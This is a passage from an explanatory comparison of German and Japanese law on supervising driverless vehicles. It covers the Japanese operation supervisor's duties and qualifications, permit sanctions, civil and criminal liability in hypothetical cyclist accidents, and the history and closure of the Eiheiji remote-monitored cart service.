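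A permit has no expiry date. The commission publishes the operator's name, the route and the hours, partly so that regular users of the road can choose another road. The operator usually needs new permission to change the plan. It can replace a vehicle with only advance notice, but it needs permission to add one, such as a fourth bus for its supervisor to oversee.

### The three roles

The permit holder is the person or company that runs the service. It must follow the plan, train the staff and appoint the supervisor, and it answers to the commission for all of them. While operating without a driver, the vehicle must display the words "automated operation in progress" to the front and rear. The sign must switch on and off with the driving system, and a driver following at a safe distance must be able to read it.

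The permit holder may put the operation supervisor (*tokutei jidō unkō shuninsha*) either in the vehicle or at a monitoring site with remote monitoring equipment.

The on-site responder goes to the scene of an accident. Only a remotely supervised service needs one, because a supervisor in the vehicle is already there.

The permit holder does not have to employ these staff itself. It may appoint a contractor's employees as supervisors and responders. It may also form a pool of qualified people who take turns. The permit holder stays responsible either way, and the commission can suspend or revoke its permit for a mistake by a contractor's employee.

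### Remote equipment or a seat on board

The enforcement rules require the remote monitoring equipment to receive, constantly and without delay, clear pictures of the vehicle's interior and of the road in every direction around it, along with clear sound and the vehicle's position. They also require a screen, a speaker or earphones, and a way for the supervisor to talk to people inside and outside the vehicle. The equipment must alert the supervisor immediately if any of these connections stops working properly, and it must have protection against cyberattacks.

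Japan's rules are more specific than Germany's about what the supervisor must be able to see and hear, but neither country's rules set a picture resolution or a maximum delay in milliseconds. In Japan, the pictures and sound must be good enough for the supervisor's duties. Applicants must state how much delay will trigger an alert, and the police decide whether that limit is sensible.

The equipment must receive the pictures constantly, but Kagoshima Prefectural Police point out that it need not show them constantly. The supervisor's screen may be blank while everything is going well. Like the German law, the Japanese rules do not require anyone to watch the road at all times, but they require the supervisor to be at the monitoring site, whereas the German Act does not specify a place.

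The equipment must also record the pictures, sound, positions, conversations and alerts. The police want a record of what reached the monitoring site, which can differ from what the vehicle's cameras filmed. For example, if the cameras filmed a cyclist clearly but the picture froze before reaching the monitoring site, the record will show that the supervisor could not have seen the cyclist. The law sets no storage period, so the police ask for a suitable one or make it a condition of the permit.

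With a supervisor on board, the permit holder does not have to pay for the monitoring equipment or the responder. The supervisor can calm passengers, put out a warning triangle and, with the right licence, drive the bus away after a fault. But the service needs one person per vehicle, like an ordinary bus. Eiheiji planned to use one remote supervisor for three carts, according to Jiji Press. Neither police text sets a maximum number of vehicles per supervisor.

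### What the supervisor does while the vehicle is running

Under the Act, a remote supervisor's only continuous duty during normal operation is to monitor whether the remote monitoring equipment is working. If it is not, the supervisor must end the operation immediately. The police check that the control for ending it is within easy reach.

The reason is that the vehicle may still be driving well when the video link fails, but if it then hit someone, nobody at the monitoring site would know. A frozen picture or delayed sound also counts as a failure if it stops the supervisor from doing the job.

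The duty does not cover the case where a supervisor happens to see the bus approaching a hole in the road. Neither police text prevents the supervisor from ending the operation then, and the control for doing so is within reach. However, a plan that required the supervisor to watch routinely for hazards and brake for them would come close to describing a driver. The Japanese definition therefore gives operators a reason to keep the supervisor out of the driving, even where human monitoring might help.

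### What the supervisor does once it has stopped

When the operation ends on a road, whether the vehicle or the supervisor ended it, the supervisor must check whether any further duty applies. National Police Agency guidance lists six things to look for:

1. orders from a police officer
2. an emergency vehicle nearby
3. illegal parking
4. an accident
5. a position on a level crossing
6. a position on the main lanes or shoulder of an expressway

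If an officer closes a road or directs traffic, the supervisor must make sure that the stopped vehicle follows the officer's orders, for example by sending an employee to drive it. The law gives no deadline, so the officer may have to wait for someone to arrive, although the police examine where staff will wait, how many there will be and whether they have a manual.

The supervisor must also keep the stopped vehicle from blocking an ambulance or fire engine. A vehicle's approved conditions can help. Ito lists the absence of emergency vehicles among the conditions for the Level 3 carts in Eiheiji, so a cart could not carry on as normal when an ambulance came close. A Level 4 vehicle with the same condition would have to stop by itself, and the supervisor would then have to ensure that it was not in the ambulance's way.

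A vehicle that stops suddenly because of heavy fog may end up where parking is forbidden. The supervisor must then immediately arrange to reposition it or move it elsewhere. Japan's usual fine for abandoned vehicles covers vehicles whose driver has left and cannot drive them away at once. It does not apply to a driverless bus, which has no driver who could have left it, so the supervisor's duty is more important.

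If nobody can drive the vehicle off a level crossing at once, the supervisor must immediately alert railway staff or the police and arrange to get it off the tracks, for example by having employees push it or by calling a tow truck. On an expressway, a remote supervisor must switch on a warning display at the back of the vehicle, and the monitoring site needs a control for it. A supervisor on board puts out a warning sign instead.

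To meet these duties, a remote service depends heavily on people near the route. A supervisor 300 kilometres away can telephone the railway, but pushing a bus takes staff on site. The operator has to find these staff a place to wait and a vehicle to travel in, and should include both in the plan.

### After an accident

If a remotely supervised bus hits a cyclist, the supervisor must notify the nearest fire service, which also runs the ambulances in Japan, and send the on-site responder to the scene. The supervisor must then tell the police when and where the accident happened, how many people died or were injured, what was damaged, how severe the injuries and damage were, what the vehicles were carrying, and what measures staff have taken.

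The responder's task is to prevent further danger on the road, for example by moving debris or a damaged vehicle to a safe place. There is no legal time limit for reaching the scene. The police assess whether the travel time from the responder's base to any point on the route is reasonable for the amount of traffic.

A supervisor on board has the same duties as a driver after an accident, which include helping the injured, preventing further danger and reporting to the police. When the supervisor is remote, they make the calls and the responder clears the road, but the injured have to wait for the ambulance crew or for help from bystanders. As a partial remedy, the police suggest that a commission can use a permit condition to require the operator to ask passengers to help the injured and make the road safe.

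### Can the supervisor tell the vehicle what to do?

As the police describe the system, the Japanese operation supervisor monitors the equipment, can end the operation and deals with what happens afterwards. Under the Act, the supervisor does not have the task of approving manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. A German technical supervisor can do this, for example by allowing a shuttle to cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry.

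If a Japanese bus comes up behind the same lorry, its driving system may pass if it can do so legally and within its operating conditions. Otherwise the bus has to wait or stop. Once the driverless operation has ended, a person can drive the bus around the lorry, either from inside or remotely. A Japanese supervisor may therefore steer from the control room at that point, which a German supervisor may not do. Kagoshima Prefectural Police give the example of a supervisor who uses remote driving to correct the position of a badly parked vehicle. The supervisor then becomes a driver and needs a driving licence, and the operator may need the separate road-use permit.

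It is less clear whether a Japanese supervisor could press a button to confirm that the road is clear and leave the steering and braking to the system. The police define a driver as someone who operates controls such as the steering wheel and brakes in response to the situation. A single confirmation probably does not meet that definition. But a supervisor who decides at every obstacle whether the bus may go is making some of the judgements that the driving system is supposed to make by itself. The police texts don't discuss this case. An operator that wanted to rely on such confirmations would be wise to describe them in its plan and ask the commission first.

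### Who may be a supervisor

The enforcement rules contain three requirements for the supervisor.

The supervisor must not have lost the sight in both eyes or the hearing in both ears, but someone who is blind in one eye or deaf in one ear can qualify.

The supervisor must be able to use the equipment that the plan requires. The police give the example of a supervisor who has to operate the monitoring equipment by hand and therefore needs full use of their arms.

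Finally, nothing else may prevent the supervisor from carrying out the duties smoothly and reliably. This is the most flexible requirement, and its meaning depends on the plan. For example, a supervisor who is supposed to drive the vehicle away after it stops needs a licence for that type of vehicle. If another employee will do this, the supervisor needs no licence because, according to City-Yuwa Partners, the supervisor is not "driving" the vehicle.

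A supervisor without a licence may still need to know some traffic law. Legal 500's *Rulemaking developments for Level 4 autonomous driving*, a lawyer's note on the draft rules from December 2022, treated some knowledge of Japanese traffic rules as part of fitness for the role, because a supervisor has to deal with illegal parking and could hardly do so without knowing where parking is illegal.

The permit holder must train each supervisor in the relevant law, the operation plan, the specifications of the driving system, and the procedure and equipment for each duty. It must state in the plan who teaches the course, how, for how long and how often. The police check that the teachers know the subject and that the time is sufficient. They do not require a set number of hours or a final examination, and the manufacturer does not have to give the course. On-site responders are also trained, but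 the law has no eligibility rules for them, and the police only check that they will be able to do the work.

Japan requires much less of the individual supervisor than Germany does. A former bus driver without a degree can do the job, and so can someone who has never driven, if the plan assigns the driving to somebody else. The Japanese authorities rely more on examining the whole service before it starts, including the training, the waiting places and the manuals. This works well if the commission understands the documents it reviews. A written procedure for reaching a stranded bus is little evidence of how a new supervisor will cope when three alarms go off together, and the rules don't require a test of that.

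### Sanctions against the permit holder

The commission enforces the law mainly through the permit. If the permit holder or its staff break the law, the commission can instruct the permit holder to correct the violation and to stop the service in the meantime. It can also suspend the permit for up to six months or revoke it for a breach of the Road Traffic Act or an order under it, or if the service no longer meets the five tests. The police may demand reports, enter the monitoring site, inspect the records and question people.

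A company whose permit is revoked cannot get another from any commission in Japan for five years. The same applies to anyone who was an officer of the company when the cause of the revocation arose, and to any other company that makes such a person an officer. Japan has no supervisor's licence, so there is none to revoke.

An ordinary suspension takes time because the permit holder has a right to be heard first. For emergencies, the chief of the local police station can provisionally suspend the permit after an accident or a breach of the law. This suspension can last until 30 days after the accident or breach, and the permit holder must get a chance to respond within five days of the order.

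Kagoshima Prefectural Police tell their officers to use this power whenever the vehicle's behaviour seems to have caused an accident. They reason that an approved system should not normally cause accidents, so such an accident probably indicates a breach of the law. The power does not apply when another car hits the back of a bus waiting at a red light, because the bus poses no urgent danger. In less clear cases, the police still advise the operator to stop the service until it knows the cause and has taken steps to prevent a repeat. One minor collision could therefore halt a service for weeks, even if nobody has yet found a fault.

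The commission can also sanction the permit holder for how the vehicle drives. Some traffic rules in the Act, such as the speed limit, bind vehicles. These apply to a driverless bus as well, so the commission can act against the permit holder if the bus speeds. Other rules, such as the ban on unnecessary sudden braking, bind drivers and do not apply because there is no driver. For such behavior, the police rely on the ministry's safety standards instead. A bus that keeps braking for no reason probably fails those standards, and running such a vehicle is itself illegal, so the commission can act on that basis. Whether a person can also be punished is a question of criminal liability.

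### The two supervisors compared

A German authority has the supervisor's papers before the service starts, whereas a Japanese plan describes how many people are available and how the operator appoints them. Japan's National Police Agency does not require the duty roster to name everyone. If supervisors take turns or work for a contractor, however, the police require the operator, as a condition of the permit, to record who served when. The only people named in the permit application are the company's officers, who may never visit the monitoring site.

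| | Germany: technical supervisor | Japan: operation supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres; not a driver | A person whom the permit holder places at a monitoring site or in the vehicle; not a driver unless they take the controls |
| Duties | Assess and release manoeuvres, deactivate the vehicle when it signals the need, evaluate its reports, contact passengers and start safety measures | Monitor the remote equipment and end the operation if it fails; deal with police orders, emergency vehicles, parking and accidents after a stop |
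| Qualifications | Engineering degree or technician's certificate, manufacturer's course, licence for the vehicle class, clean record | Sufficient sight and hearing, ability to use the equipment, fitness for the duties, operator's training; licence only if the plan has them drive |
| Who appoints | The keeper, who may take the role if qualified | The permit holder, who may choose a contractor's employee |
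| Identification to the authority | Certificate of conduct and register extracts before approval; name and proof of qualification on request | Number of people and method of appointment in the plan; not every name required; records of who served when for rotas and contractors |

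## Who is liable when a supervised vehicle causes harm

When a driverless shuttle injures a cyclist in Germany or Japan, the company that runs the shuttle usually has to compensate the cyclist, even if nobody made a mistake. Criminal punishment, however, requires a person who was at fault, and the supervisor is an obvious candidate.

### Germany: the keeper pays first

Germany applies its existing compensation rules to driverless vehicles. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes the keeper liable for injuries and property damage that a vehicle causes in operation, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary external event. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, technical defects and errors of the automatic system do not normally count as force majeure, because they are part of the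 risk of operating the vehicle.

The Act exempts vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 km/h from this strict liability, and some driverless shuttles are about that slow. Parliament closed this gap, and since 2021 the exemption has not applied to autonomous vehicles while they drive themselves.

The keeper's strict liability for automated driving is capped at €10 million for personal injury and €2 million for property damage, twice the ordinary limits, according to *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS. A victim who wants more has to prove that somebody was at fault. A victim who was partly to blame, such as a cyclist riding at night without lights, may also receive less.

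In Germany, a cyclist harmed by a supervised vehicle can claim directly from the keeper's liability insurer, without first finding out whether a person or a program made the mistake. The 2021 legislation also amended the Compulsory Insurance Act to require the keeper's policy to cover the technical supervisor. This requirement is specific to autonomous vehicles, although CMS writes that Germany has no such requirement.

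### The supervisor's own liability in Germany

In an ordinary accident, the driver is liable alongside the keeper. Section 18 of Germany's Road Traffic Act presumes that the driver was at fault, and drivers can avoid liability only by proving that they took proper care. This presumption does not apply to the technical supervisor, who is not a driver.

The supervisor is liable under section 823 of the Civil Code, the general rule on wrongful harm, only if the cyclist proves that the supervisor breached a duty, was at least negligent and thereby caused the injury. Such a claim is considerably harder to win than one against a bus driver, especially for someone unfamiliar with the control room. Staff who drive a broken-down shuttle by hand presumably count as drivers, so section 18 would apply to them.

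An injured cyclist will rarely need to sue the supervisor, because the insurer already owes the compensation. The supervisor is also fairly well protected financially. The compulsory policy covers negligence but not intentional harm, and German labour courts limit what employees must pay for mistakes at work. An employee normally owes nothing for slight negligence and a share for ordinary negligence, but may owe the full amount for gross negligence.

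According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a keeper who neglects the statutory maintenance and daily checks may also be liable for fault under section 823. This could matter to a victim whose losses exceed the ceiling.

### Recovering the money from the manufacturer

After paying the cyclist, the insurer may try to recover the money from the manufacturer. It has to show that the shuttle was defective, which is difficult with driving software. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that such claims often fail because insurers cannot prove a specific breach of duty and have limited access to the vehicle's data. But they also cite legal scholars who expect the cost of accidents to move gradually from keepers and their insurers to manufacturers.

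What counts as a defect is not obvious. *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge* (Schwartz, 2025), a doctoral thesis on liability for self-driving vehicles, discusses several possible standards, including comparison with a human driver and with other systems on the market. If the shuttle braked as quickly as a careful human would have, but half a second later than a competitor's, it would pass the first test and might fail the second.

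Germany has reformed its product liability law to implement an EU directive. The Bundestag passed the new act in October 2026, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The act covers software and AI systems, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Lawyers had long disagreed about whether software was a product under the old law. A shuttle is a product under both the old and new law, so the change matters most for claims against a company that supplied only the driving software or the control room's software.

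The reform should also make defects easier to prove, because the directive eases the burden of proof for victims when a product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. DIHK's *Product liability extended*, a summary of the ministry's draft by the German chambers of commerce, lists new duties to disclose evidence and the removal of liability ceilings, which the old act had set at €85 million for personal injury. However, according to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026), the new rules were drafted for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A shuttle the manufacturer sold before then would normally remain under the old law, even if the accident happens in 2028.

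Section 1g(7) of Germany's Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, 1909) lets third parties demand the stored data from the vehicle's keeper if they need it for a claim arising from an accident. But the Act's list of data doesn't include the camera pictures, so the records may not show what the supervisor saw on the screen.

### Fines and criminal negligence in Germany

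A human driver who runs a red light gets a fine and penalty points, but the technical supervisor does not drive, so a shuttle's traffic violation should not by itself lead to a fine for the supervisor. Section 24 of the Road Traffic Act allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches of ordinances made under the Act, but only where the ordinance attaches a fine to the specific duty. A keeper probably has more to fear from losing the operating area's approval than from a fine.

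Criminal liability is the more serious risk for the supervisor. The Criminal Code punishes negligent bodily injury with up to three years in prison or a fine, and negligent homicide with up to five years or a fine. Neither offence is limited to drivers. The prosecution must prove that the supervisor breached a duty of care, that the harm was foreseeable and that proper conduct would have prevented it.

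Many control-room mistakes are failures to act. German law punishes an omission only if the person had a legal duty to prevent the harm. The supervisor's statutory duties probably create one, at least once the vehicle has signalled that it needs to be deactivated. It is less clear whether a supervisor who notices a danger without an alert from the vehicle has the same duty.

Only natural persons can commit crimes under German law, so a court can convict a manager who understaffed the control room but not the bus company itself. The authorities can impose a regulatory fine on the company if its managers committed an offence. According to CMS, criminal liability for defective products is well established in Germany, but nobody has yet clarified how it applies to autonomous driving. Investigators might struggle to find a culprit among several hundred engineers who each worked on a small part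 of the system.

### Japan: the operator pays unless it can prove three things

Japan also puts the company that runs the vehicle first. Under Article 3 of the Automobile Liability Security Act, whoever operates a vehicle for their own benefit is liable if it kills or injures someone. For a driverless service, this will normally be the permit holder. The operator can avoid liability only by proving all of the following:

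- The operator and the driver took due care in operating the vehicle.
- The victim or another third party was at fault.
- The vehicle had no structural defect or malfunction.

Liability is formally based on fault, but the operator bears the burden of proof and rarely meets it. The third condition, that the vehicle had no defect or malfunction, is especially hard to prove when the vehicle drives itself. If the shuttle hit a cyclist whom a careful driver would have avoided, the operator would have to explain how that happened without a defect or malfunction.

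Article 3 covers death and injury but not property damage, so a cyclist must claim for a wrecked bicycle under Japan's Civil Code, generally by proving that the operator or its staff were at fault. Germany's strict liability also covers the bicycle.

City-Yuwa Partners note that the same Act's compulsory insurance requirement applies to autonomous vehicles. The policy pays up to ¥1.2 million for an injury, ¥30 million for a death and ¥40 million for the most severe lasting disabilities. A badly broken leg can easily cost more than ¥1.2 million, including lost wages, and the operator or its voluntary insurer then owes the rest.

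A negligent supervisor in Japan may also be personally liable under the Civil Code, and so may the employer. Courts limit how much an employer can recover from an employee, so the supervisor's financial risk is probably modest here too. The operator or its insurer can claim against the manufacturer under the Product Liability Act. The Act covers only physical goods, so it applies to a shuttle with faulty software but not to software supplied on its own.

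A transport ministry study group examined these rules in March 2018 and recommended keeping the operator's liability for vehicles up to Level 4. It also recommended looking for ways to make insurers' claims against manufacturers more effective. The group expected a vehicle to stay safe when a communication link fails or outside data are wrong. A vehicle that can't do so may have a defect within the meaning of Article 3, in which case the operator has to pay.

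The Japanese government returned to the question of liability after driverless services became legal. In December 2023 it created a sub-working group on social rules for automated vehicles because it considered predictable legal liability essential for introducing them. The transport ministry added a working group on driverless taxis in September 2024. According to City-Yuwa Partners, that group's interim summary of 30 May 2025 covered safety standards, investigating accidents to prevent them from recurring, and compensation.

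### Criminal negligence in Japan

Since 2014 Japan has had a separate statute for drivers who kill or injure people, which punishes negligent driving with up to seven years in prison or a fine. The Road Traffic Act excludes driverless operation from "driving", so this offence probably does not apply to a supervisor who never touches the controls.

The Penal Code's general offence of professional negligence still applies to people whose regular activities can endanger others. This could include a supervisor, a maintenance engineer, or a manager at the operator or the manufacturer. To convict, a court would have to find that the person could have foreseen the accident and failed to take reasonable steps to avoid it. The penalty is up to five years in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million.

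The difficult question is whether the accident was foreseeable. Engineers know that driving software will sometimes make mistakes, so prosecutors could argue that an accident of some kind was foreseeable. The defence could answer that nobody could have foreseen this mistake at this junction, and that the transport ministry had approved the vehicle. Depending on which argument courts accept, either almost anyone who develops such a system risks prosecution or very few people do.

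Neither country has much case law on these questions. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages cite no judgment on a technical supervisor in their chapter on liability. German courts have had little occasion to issue one because, according to the KBA, no vehicle in the country had a Level 4 operating permit as of 27 April 2026. City-Yuwa Partners' December 2025 overview of Japanese law mentions no ruling or prosecution involving an operation supervisor. How the rules would apply to a particular accident must therefore be partly inferred.

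### A cyclist is hit after a release in Germany

A German shuttle is waiting behind a parked lorry and proposes to pass it on the left. The supervisor looks at the pictures and approves the manoeuvre. The shuttle pulls out and hits an oncoming cyclist, who suffers a broken leg.

The keeper's insurer has to pay for the treatment, the lost earnings, the pain and the bicycle. This claim doesn't depend on whether the release was a mistake.

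The supervisor's liability depends largely on what the picture showed. The release was probably negligent if the cyclist was clearly visible and the supervisor overlooked them, or if the lorry hid the oncoming lane. But if the lane was clear and the cyclist turned into it two seconds later, the supervisor probably did nothing wrong.

In all three cases the shuttle should have stayed where it was, because the law requires it to check a released manoeuvre and not carry it out if it would endanger somebody. The fact that it moved suggests a defect, which gives the insurer a reason to pursue the manufacturer.

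A supervisor on trial would probably point to this second check and argue that they could rely on the shuttle to catch the mistake. This defence is not very strong, because the Act also requires the supervisor to assess the danger. The manufacturer can't simply blame the supervisor either. Both may be liable to the cyclist for the same injury, in which case they or their insurers would have to divide the cost.

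### A cyclist is hit after a failure to stop in Japan

The comparable human mistake in Japan is failing to end the operation, because a Japanese supervisor does not approve manoeuvres. Suppose the video from the shuttle freezes and an alarm sounds. The supervisor must end the operation immediately but decides to wait for the video to return, and twenty seconds later the shuttle hits a cyclist.

If a supervised shuttle injures a cyclist, the operator has to compensate the cyclist unless it can prove that it took due care and that the shuttle had no defect. It has no realistic chance of proving due care if its supervisor ignored an alarm.

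A criminal case against the supervisor would be less straightforward. The supervisor clearly breached a duty, and a shuttle that had stopped 20 seconds earlier would not have reached the cyclist. But the duty exists mainly so that someone notices an accident and sends help, so the defence could argue that its purpose was not to prevent the collision. That argument fails if the delay made the injury worse, for example because nobody called an ambulance for ten minutes.

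If the video feed was working and the supervisor saw a shuttle heading for a cyclist, a prosecutor would have to derive a duty to intervene from the general law of negligence. The defence would reply that the Level 4 driving law deliberately does not make the supervisor a driver.

Japanese investigators may have better evidence than their German colleagues, because the monitoring equipment has to record the pictures it received.

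### Three changes to the facts

**The supervisor never saw the alert.** If a German supervisor misses a request to pass a lorry, the shuttle stays where it is. Missing a signal to deactivate the vehicle is dangerous. A supervisor who had left the room or was asleep would probably be negligent. If the alarm made no sound because the loudspeaker was broken, whoever was responsible for the equipment is more likely to be at fault. The same distinction is likely to matter in Japan when the supervisor misses an alarm about the monitoring equipment. In every case, the keeper or operator has to pay the cyclist.

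**The link had failed.** A German shuttle must stop by itself when it loses its radio link. If it drives on and hits the cyclist, the supervisor is not at fault because they could not have prevented it. The keeper pays, since a failed link is unlikely to count as force majeure, and the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In Japan, the supervisor's fault depends on what failed. If only the video had failed, the supervisor still had to end the operation. If the command to stop could not reach the shuttle either, it makes little sense to blame the supervisor for not sending it. The operator remains liable because, on the 2018 study group's reasoning, a vehicle that becomes unsafe without its link may well be defective.

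A supervisor might be talking to a frightened passenger in one shuttle when a second shuttle signals a fault. German law requires the supervisor to contact the passenger without delay, but the supervisor cannot deal with both problems at once. It then matters who assigned one person so many vehicles. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper must guarantee that the supervisor's tasks are fulfilled, so a manager who ignored earlier complaints about overload may be more at fault than the supervisor. The supervisor may also be at fault, because German law can treat it as negligent to accept a task that one knows one cannot manage.

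In Japan, the police will compare the staffing with the operation plan. An operator that gave the supervisor more vehicles than its plan allowed has broken the law and can lose its permit. If the operator followed the plan, prosecutors will find it harder to show that a manager was negligent, because the public safety commission had reviewed and approved the arrangement. That approval does not release the operator from compensating the cyclist.

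### Harm that is nobody's fault

In both countries, some accidents may leave a responsibility gap, where no individual is at fault. The most likely example is a shuttle that fails to recognise a cyclist and so doesn't alert the supervisor, who is not required to watch the road. The keeper maintained the shuttle properly, and the engineers tested it as well as anyone could at the time. The cyclist still receives compensation.

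The manufacturer may not have to pay in such a case either. In both Germany and Japan, it can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it supplied the product. The cost then stays with the keeper or operator and its insurer. A keeper or operator that has many such accidents will probably pay higher premiums, even though no court has found anyone to blame.

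It is harder for the cyclist to get compensation if the shuttle was hacked, because the attacker is at fault but may never be found. According to CMS, a German keeper is generally not liable for unauthorised use unless its negligence made that use possible. The manufacturer may be liable if it neglected its cybersecurity duties, but the cyclist would have to prove this. For Japan, the 2018 study group proposed treating a hacked vehicle like a stolen car, so the government's compensation scheme for traffic victims would pay if the owner had taken proper precautions.

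## Japan, 2023 to 2026: driverless services under remote monitoring

Eiheiji was the first town in Japan to run vehicles under the new permit. Its electric carts carried passengers without a driver from 21 May 2023 until 31 March 2026. One person in a monitoring room oversaw up to three carts at a time.

### Three approvals in six weeks

The carts needed approval as vehicles, a registration to carry paying passengers and a permit for driverless operation.

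AIST, the research institute that had converted the Yamaha carts, applied for the vehicle approval. The transport ministry's regional bureau granted it on 30 March 2023, two days before the amended Road Traffic Act took effect. The ministry said in *運転者を必要としない自動運転車（レベル４）の認可について* (2023) that the cart needed no driver, on board or remote.

The passenger registration followed on 2 May, according to the ministry's *運転者を配置しないレベル４での自動運転移動サービスの開始について* (2023). This type of registration lets local bodies charge fares for rides in private vehicles, usually where bus and taxi companies don't provide enough transport. Eiheiji's carts were a municipal service from the start, and nobody had to show that they could make a profit.

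Fukui's public safety commission issued its permit number 1 on 11 May to Machizukuri ZEN Connect, a local company that ran the service for the town. The permit covered three seven-seat carts and one spare, according to METI's *Operation of Automated Driving Vehicle with a Level 4 System Approved* (2023). The first cart set off ten days later in front of two national politicians and a crowd of reporters.

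### A route with few surprises

The Level 4 carts kept the Level 3 carts' guide wire, 12 km/h limit and two-kilometre route, which ended near the gate of the Eiheiji temple. Radio tags also guided them. The approved conditions excluded darkness, dense fog, snow and rain heavy enough to hide a pedestrian from the sensors. The sensors included an AI camera, radar and ultrasonic sonar, according to the city of Takayama's (高山市) notes on the service.

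According to the timetable in the Fukui Public Safety Commission's permit notice (2023), the carts made three round trips an hour at weekends and on public holidays, with the first departure at 10 am and the last at 3 pm. On weekdays they ran only when there was demand. From late December to the end of February the service normally closed.

The notice also gives the reasoning on disruption to other traffic, one of the tests for a permit. Cars may not use the path, few people walk or cycle there, and about 1.5 metres remain free to the right of a cart even when it has stopped. A stranded cart therefore caused little disruption, unlike a bus blocking a lane on a city street, and the supervisor could wait for a colleague to arrive.

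### Three carts per person, before and after Level 4

Eiheiji reached its supervision ratio of one person to three carts well before Level 4. Records from the transport ministry (国土交通省) list the exemptions that allowed each step. The table also uses the ministry's outline of the trial begun in December 2020, *永平寺町における無人自動運転移動サービスの試験運行の概要* (2020), and the town's presentation, *自動運転「ZEN drive」の取組について* (永平寺町, 2023).

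| Stage | Remote staff | Staff on the carts |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs from August 2020 | One person for two carts | Nobody |
| Trial service from December 2020 | One person for three carts | An attendant in the back seat of each cart, who was not a driver |
| Level 3 service from March 2021 | One person for up to three carts | Nobody |
| Level 4 service from May 2023 | One person for up to three carts | Nobody |

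The remote worker's job became lighter at each stage. Level 3 freed the operator from constantly watching the carts' surroundings, as the ministry noted in *永平寺ラストマイル自動運転車（レベル３）の認可* (2021). Level 4 also removed the duty to be ready to take over. METI's *Automated Driving Vehicle Approved as Automated Operation Level 4 System* (2023) states that the carts needed no operator at a remote location. But the Road Traffic Act still required a supervisor there, so the town kept the same number of people in the monitoring room.

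Level 4 may have increased staffing, because a permit holder with a remote supervisor must also have an on-site responder ready. At 12 km/h a cart takes ten minutes each way, so two carts are enough for three round trips an hour if they turn round reasonably quickly. A conventional service at that frequency would have needed two drivers, while the driverless one needed a supervisor and a responder. The responder could do other work while waiting, and the driverless service compares better when all three carts are running. But on a quiet weekday, when one cart is enough, a single driver would have been cheaper.

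### A parked bicycle

On 29 October 2023 a cart carrying passengers touched a bicycle parked at the edge of the path. Nobody was hurt, but the operator stopped the service. Anis (2023) reported the halt on a Malaysian car website in *Japan halts first fully self driving vehicle pilot project*.

AIST traced the accident, in which a cart touched a bicycle, to the camera's recognition software. The software had been trained on too few pictures of bicycles without a rider. AIST trained it on more such pictures, and the carts returned in March 2024 after more than four months out of service. The service would have closed for much of that time anyway because of winter.

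The supervisor could hardly have prevented this accident. The cart did not recognise the obstacle, so nothing triggered a stop or an alarm, and the law did not require the supervisor to watch the path. A cart at 12 km/h covers the last five metres in a second and a half. In that time, even a supervisor who was watching would have had to notice the bicycle on one of several screens, realise that the cart was not going to stop, and press the button. The attendants of December 2020 were better placed to see such an accident coming, but the town had since stopped using them.

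### Why Eiheiji stopped

The Eiheiji service closed on 31 March 2026. In *まさかの休止！*, the journalist Momota (2026) treats the closure as a surprise because several ministries and the police had used Eiheiji to test both the technology and the law. The Japanese term in the title, *kyūshi* (休止), means a suspension, which leaves open a return.

It is uncertain how the town weighed its reasons. The date is the last day of Japan's fiscal year, which suggests a planned budget decision more than a sudden breakdown. Earlier records show that the service's finances were weak and that supervision was only part of the problem.

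**Demand** was low and uneven. The town's nomination for a national digitalisation award, *推薦調書（実装部門）*, gives the average number of passengers per day:

| Fiscal year | Passengers per day |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.6 |
| 2019 | 63.9 |
| 2020 | 14.2 |
| 2021 | 9.9 |

The pandemic lowered the last figure, and all four predate Level 4. When fares began in December 2020, an adult paid ¥100 a ride. At that fare, ten passengers a day would bring in ¥1,000, little more than an hour's pay at the minimum wage of the time. Even the 64 daily passengers of 2019 would have brought in only about ¥6,400, roughly a day's pay for one person on the minimum wage. Nearly all of the service's costs, including the supervisor, had to be paid from other sources.

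The town had hoped that visitors to the temple would support the service. *永平寺町地域公共交通会議*, a government summary of the town's transport plans, describes using income from tourists to sustain transport for residents. Tourists came at peak times, and a test of maximum demand over the Golden Week holidays attracted 1,400 passengers. But the carts could not run after dark or in bad weather, and they were slow, taking ten minutes to cover two kilometres.

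The town wrote in its nomination that having one remote worker for three carts had held down spending on drivers. That compares the service with three carts that each have a driver, and the comparison is less favourable if the town would otherwise have run fewer carts or none. With so few passengers, even one supervisor's wages are high per ride. Letting each supervisor oversee more carts would not have helped much, because the town had only three in service.

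The vehicles and the route were hard to change. A research institute had converted the carts, so the town could not order a replacement from a dealer when one wore out. The carts' age and the cost of maintaining equipment that almost nobody else used may therefore have contributed to the closure.

The wire also limited the service. In an interview with the NLI Research Institute (2021), *ジェロントロジー対談*, the mayor, Kawai, talked of extending the service into the villages. The interviewer objected that older residents who need transport may move to a care home or die within five years of the town laying a wire to their house. Kawai agreed that a wire to every door was unrealistic and suggested village centres or empty houses as stops.

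Kawai also mentioned a simpler service, in which residents with ordinary driving licences take their neighbours door to door. Passengers book by telephone half an hour ahead. This "neighbour taxi" attracted about 3.5 times as many passengers a day as the community bus, according to Takayama City (高山市). The mayor planned to begin with such taxis and bring in automated vehicles once the town ran out of volunteer drivers.

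The search for drivers continued after the carts stopped. Momota's *トラック運転手がタクシーを走らせる？* (2026) describes a government-supported project in Eiheiji and neighbouring Katsuyama in which freight drivers also take on other transport work. If the project succeeds, it will address the same driver shortage as the carts, but without a remote supervisor.

### Trials described as Level 4

Other prefectures have issued permits since 2024 for services including a shuttle at the Haneda Innovation City complex in Tokyo, a short bus route in Matsuyama and a busway on another disused railway in Hitachi. However, many services that Japanese cities advertise as Level 4 are still trials, and they often use the label to describe what the vehicle could do rather than how it is supervised.

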